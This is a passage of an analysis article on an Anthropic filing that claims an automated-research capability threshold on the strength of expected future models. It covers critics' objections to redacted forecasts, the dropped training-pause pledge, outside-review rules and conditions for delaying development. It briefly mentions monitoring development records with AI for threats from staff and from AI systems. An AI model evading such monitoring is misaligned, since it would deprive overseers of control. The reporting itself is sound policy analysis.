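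Anthropic has a good reason for including expectations. It says in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, which show a change only after it has happened. Suppose AI tools double a lab's research speed in January. The first model to benefit comes out in April, and analysts need two more, in July and October, to tell a lasting speedup from a single jump. By October, the lab has made as much progress in nine months as it would have made in eighteen at the old speed. A company that waited for those models' scores would add safeguards long after it needed them.

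The drawback is that outsiders have even less to check, since Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models from METR's report. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify the future models or the size and date of the expected acceleration. Nobody can test a forecast without a number or a deadline, whereas new scores can show that an observed doubling was wrong. Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give lawmakers the full evidence without disclosing it to rival labs.

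### What crossing the threshold changes

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive argued that it made no sense to bind the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

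Anthropic now lists what it plans to do itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models for dangerous tendencies, keeping records of all critical AI development work, and using AI to search those records for threats from staff and from AI systems. For the industry, it recommends that developers show that even hackers backed by a powerful state could not make catastrophic harm much more likely by stealing their models. It also recommends that they show that their own employees, including the chief executive, could not misuse the models. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet those standards alone.

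Anthropic makes firmer commitments about "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross the automated-research threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must see a version with almost nothing removed and publish an assessment. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. These rules would address some of Gyges's complaints about METR, though they still allow reviewers to have friends at Anthropic.

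Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That condition would be hard to meet, since OpenAI's best public model was within a point of Anthropic's in August. If it were met, Anthropic would delay as needed until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs.

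The November announcement leaves it unclear whether the rule on outside review applies yet. Anthropic says it has met the threshold because of what it expects from future models, but a rule about highly capable models can only apply to a particular model. In the filing, Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, it still listed the July version as current. It has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027.
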